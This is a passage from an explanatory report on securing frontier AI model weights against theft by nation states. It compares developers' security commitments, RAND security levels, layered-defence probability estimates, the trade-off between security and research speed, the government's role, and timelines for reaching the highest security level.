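The company has since moved further away from fixed requirements. Its policy once listed specific controls for each level, but the company found the lists "overly rigid" and dropped them when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now publishes regular Risk Reports and a roadmap of goals instead. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review of those reports. With these changes, outsiders can learn more about the remaining risks but have a harder time identifying a broken promise.

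The older documents still indicate what the company considered worthwhile. In October 2024 it made non-binding plans for decoy files that looked like model weights, regular sweeps of its offices for listening devices, and red-team tests that simulated insiders and compromised suppliers.

### What other developers have promised

Companies' commitments differ in which attackers they cover. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security in line with RAND's levels, from SL2 for models with certain dangerous abilities to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. xAI's 2025 risk framework aimed to prevent theft by a motivated non-state attacker, which is roughly the aim of ASL-3.

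Meta promised in its 2025 framework to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required stronger security for more dangerous models and, for the highest category of danger, a halt to further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

A commitment to meet a RAND security level is easier to check than a commitment to do what is practicable, because RAND has published what each level involves. But a commitment that applies only once a model has some future ability depends on the developer noticing that ability in time. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out confidently that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. Defences against states take years to build, so a developer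 that waits for certainty before starting will start too late.

### The distance from SL3 to SL5

Two levels is a large difference at the top of the five-level scale, where the steps are biggest. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

The table shows why the extra layers matter, assuming a state's operation has a 60% chance of defeating any one layer. In the middle column, the layers are assumed to be fully independent. The right-hand column adds a 5% chance that the attacker has a way to defeat every layer at once, such as a tampered chip or a well-placed insider.

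| Layers | Chance of theft if the layers are independent | With a 5% chance of defeating all of them at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (SL3) | 36% | 39% |
| 4 (SL4) | 13% | 17% |
| 8 (SL5) | 2% | 7% |

With these numbers, a developer at SL3 would fall far short of the proposed "state-proof" standard, which allows a 10 to 20% chance of theft over two years. A developer at SL4 could meet the lower end of that range if it faced only one such operation in that time. Moving to SL5 would reduce the risk a good deal, but most of the remaining risk would come from the shared weakness, so removing that weakness would help more than adding a ninth layer.

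Rosen said that to move up the scale, the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. Better monitoring software would not close the routes of attack that these changes address.

The most detailed plan for the top level is the SL5 Standard, a proposal from May 2026. It sets out 43 controls and has a target date of 2028 or 2029, which is ambitious for companies that have yet to reach SL4. Besides putting the controls in place, a developer has to show that they work together on systems that it changes every week.

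### What security costs in research speed

Mehta reports that isolation, supplier checks and restricted access would all slow AI development. A researcher on an isolated network can't simply download a new software tool. A developer that buys chips only from suppliers it has checked may wait longer for them.

A rough calculation shows why a company might hesitate to adopt stricter security. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and stricter security would slow its progress by 10%, or about 1.2 months a year. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the expected loss from theft is six months multiplied by the chance of theft. A company that considered only its lead should therefore accept the slowdown only if the new measures cut the yearly chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points, so a cut from 15% to 1% would not be enough.

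A cut from 15% to 1% might be well worth 1.2 months to everyone else. The calculation leaves out the harm a stolen model could do to people outside the company, such as victims of the cyberattacks it makes possible. Harm to outsiders is a common reason for regulation, and it supports Neuberger's view that the government should require more. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* also argues that the size of the investment gives companies the wrong incentives.

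Competition makes the problem worse. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, whereas a shared requirement that slowed them all equally would leave their relative positions unchanged. Companies could still object that the requirement would help foreign developers, since it wouldn't bind them.

The 10% slowdown is only an example, and the real figure could be much larger or smaller. It depends partly on how well a developer designs its tools. A restricted interface that lets researchers do nearly everything they did before slows them down only a little, whereas an isolated network with slow approval for every file could slow them down a lot. AI agents may also reduce the slowdown by handling reviews and approvals that would otherwise hold people up.

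### What a government can add

Rosen argued that the companies would benefit from the government's expertise and its classified assessments of the threat. Companies can't easily buy a substitute for the assessments. An OC5 operation may use tools that no private security company has seen, but an intelligence agency may know about them from spying on the people who built them. The agency may also know that a particular supplier or employee is working for a foreign service.

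The companies are already trying to acquire some of the expertise. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. The chief executive of Strider, a firm that tracks state espionage, said states now target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Former intelligence officers know how such operations work, which should help a developer design its defences. But they can't pass on classified warnings without their old agencies' agreement.

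Anthropic offers versions of Claude for national security work in Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds, which run on isolated networks. Users need a security clearance and work from approved networks. So a developer can run a capable model with no connection to the public internet and still have customers.

The example also shows the drawbacks of isolation. In February 2026 the most capable of these isolated versions was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while ordinary customers could use the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. The isolated versions serve only a small, vetted group. Isolation also protects a model only if every copy is isolated, and a foreign thief could still go after the copies of Sonnet 4.5 that serve commercial customers.

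Government networks are also vulnerable to state hackers. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (December 2026) described break-ins at US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. American officials suspected hackers tied to China, who had used Artex, an AI-powered tool that can automate attacks on many organisations. If the officials are right, a developer that copied the government's ordinary security practices would still be vulnerable. The useful part of government help is agencies' knowledge of attackers and their experience protecting a few of their most secret systems.

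*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* favours a partnership in which the government contributes resources and companies contribute their knowledge of AI, but it accepts that government involvement carries risks. One is that a state that helps secure the weights may find it easier to take them. RAND warns that a company would struggle to protect its weights from its own government. A developer could limit this risk by accepting intelligence and advice without giving officials access to the weights.

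### Three answers to whether a state can be stopped

The most optimistic view is that developers can stop a state after several years of work. The SL5 Standard assumes this, and *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* calls the problem tractable with enough investment and a public-private partnership. This view relies heavily on hardware that nobody has finished building, such as the secure weight module. If that hardware works, a developer could keep serving customers at close to SL5.

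A second answer is that stopping a state requires network isolation. RAND's top security level requires it except where the model is serving users, Rosen put it first among the changes she wanted, and Anthropic has said that it might eventually become necessary. Isolation is difficult because developers earn their money from models that answer questions over the internet. A developer would have to use RAND's exception and leave its most commercially important servers outside the isolated network, or stop selling its best model.

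On the pessimistic view, nobody can protect a file in daily use from a state determined to steal it. Some of RAND's experts thought that no system could seriously obstruct an OC5 operation. A participant in the dispute over Anthropic's commitments made a narrower argument about cloud computing, that it would be nearly impossible to stop an attacker with practically unlimited physical access to a machine that decrypts the weights to use them.

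These answers often concern different copies of the weights, so they conflict less than they seem to. The pessimists' description fits copies on a cloud company's servers, at least until better hardware is available. An unreleased model needs no public servers and can have far fewer copies, so isolating it is realistic. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes starting with these internal models. They are often the ones a state would most want, because distillation is no substitute for them.

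Developers use even their internal models for research and programming, and thousands of employees and AI agents may send them requests. A spy could try to recruit any of the thousands of people who use an isolated network. Isolation works best if most users can only send the model requests and very few people can change the systems that hold its weights.

The main remaining disagreement is about OC5 operations against an isolated model. Optimists can point out that the attacker would have to defeat eight layers of defense. Pessimists can reply that Stuxnet got into Iran's nuclear plant even though the plant was isolated. Stuxnet only had to get in and do damage, whereas a thief also has to get terabytes of data out of an isolated network, which is much harder. But an AI developer has to let hundreds of researchers use its model, which the plant's owners didn't have to do with their centrifuges.

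### The published dates and probabilities

Very few people have published numbers on any of this, and the numbers they have published measure different things.

| Source | Estimate | What it assumes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | SL5 was not yet possible, and adequate security would need large investments starting at once | AI improves rapidly over the following few years |
| *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* | SL5 could take five years of research and development | Massive investment, probably with government involvement |
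| SL5 Standard, 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | A target for its 43 controls, not a forecast that developers will adopt them |
| Gekker and colleagues, 2026 | 18 months to four years for hardware that resists tampering by states | Leading firms' estimates for one component |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | No frontier developer can yet stop the most capable states | Gives no date for when one will |
| Online proposal for "state-proof" security | An 80 to 90% chance that a theft fails over two years | A definition of success, not an estimate of anyone's security |
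| Participant in the dispute over cloud companies | A 6% chance in a year that one of three cloud companies would think an attempt worth the risk | A personal guess about companies, not states |

None of these figures is the probability that a state will steal a particular developer's weights by a particular date. The dates are more useful, and they are fairly consistent. Five years of work starting from RAND's 2024 report would end in 2029, the later of the SL5 Standard's two dates. Five years starting in December 2026 would end in late 2031. Which end date is more accurate depends on how much of the work developers have already done, and the ratings at or below SL3 suggest they haven't done much.

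A developer would be exposed in the meantime, so how it gets to SL5 matters as well as when. Suppose a state's chance of stealing its best model is 20% a year at SL3, 10% at SL4 and 2% at SL5. The total risk over five years would be as follows:

| Path | Chance of at least one theft in five years |
|---|---|
| SL3 for all five years | 67% |
| SL3 for three years, then SL5 | 51% |
| SL3 for one year, then SL4 | 48% |
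| SL3 for one year, SL4 for two, then SL5 | 38% |

A developer that reached SL4 within a year and never went further would do slightly better over this period than one that spent three years at SL3 before jumping to SL5. So it would be a mistake to neglect the available improvements while waiting for perfect hardware. Over a longer period, the developer that jumped to SL5 would do better, because its yearly risk would then be a fifth of the risk at SL4.

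The total also doesn't account for differences between the models that could be stolen. A model stolen in the first year might be obsolete by the third, while one stolen in the fifth year would be much more capable. If models become more dangerous every year, a developer should care most about how secure it will be when it trains the first model it must not lose. Nobody knows when that will be, and if it happens before 2028, even the most ambitious published schedule would be too slow.
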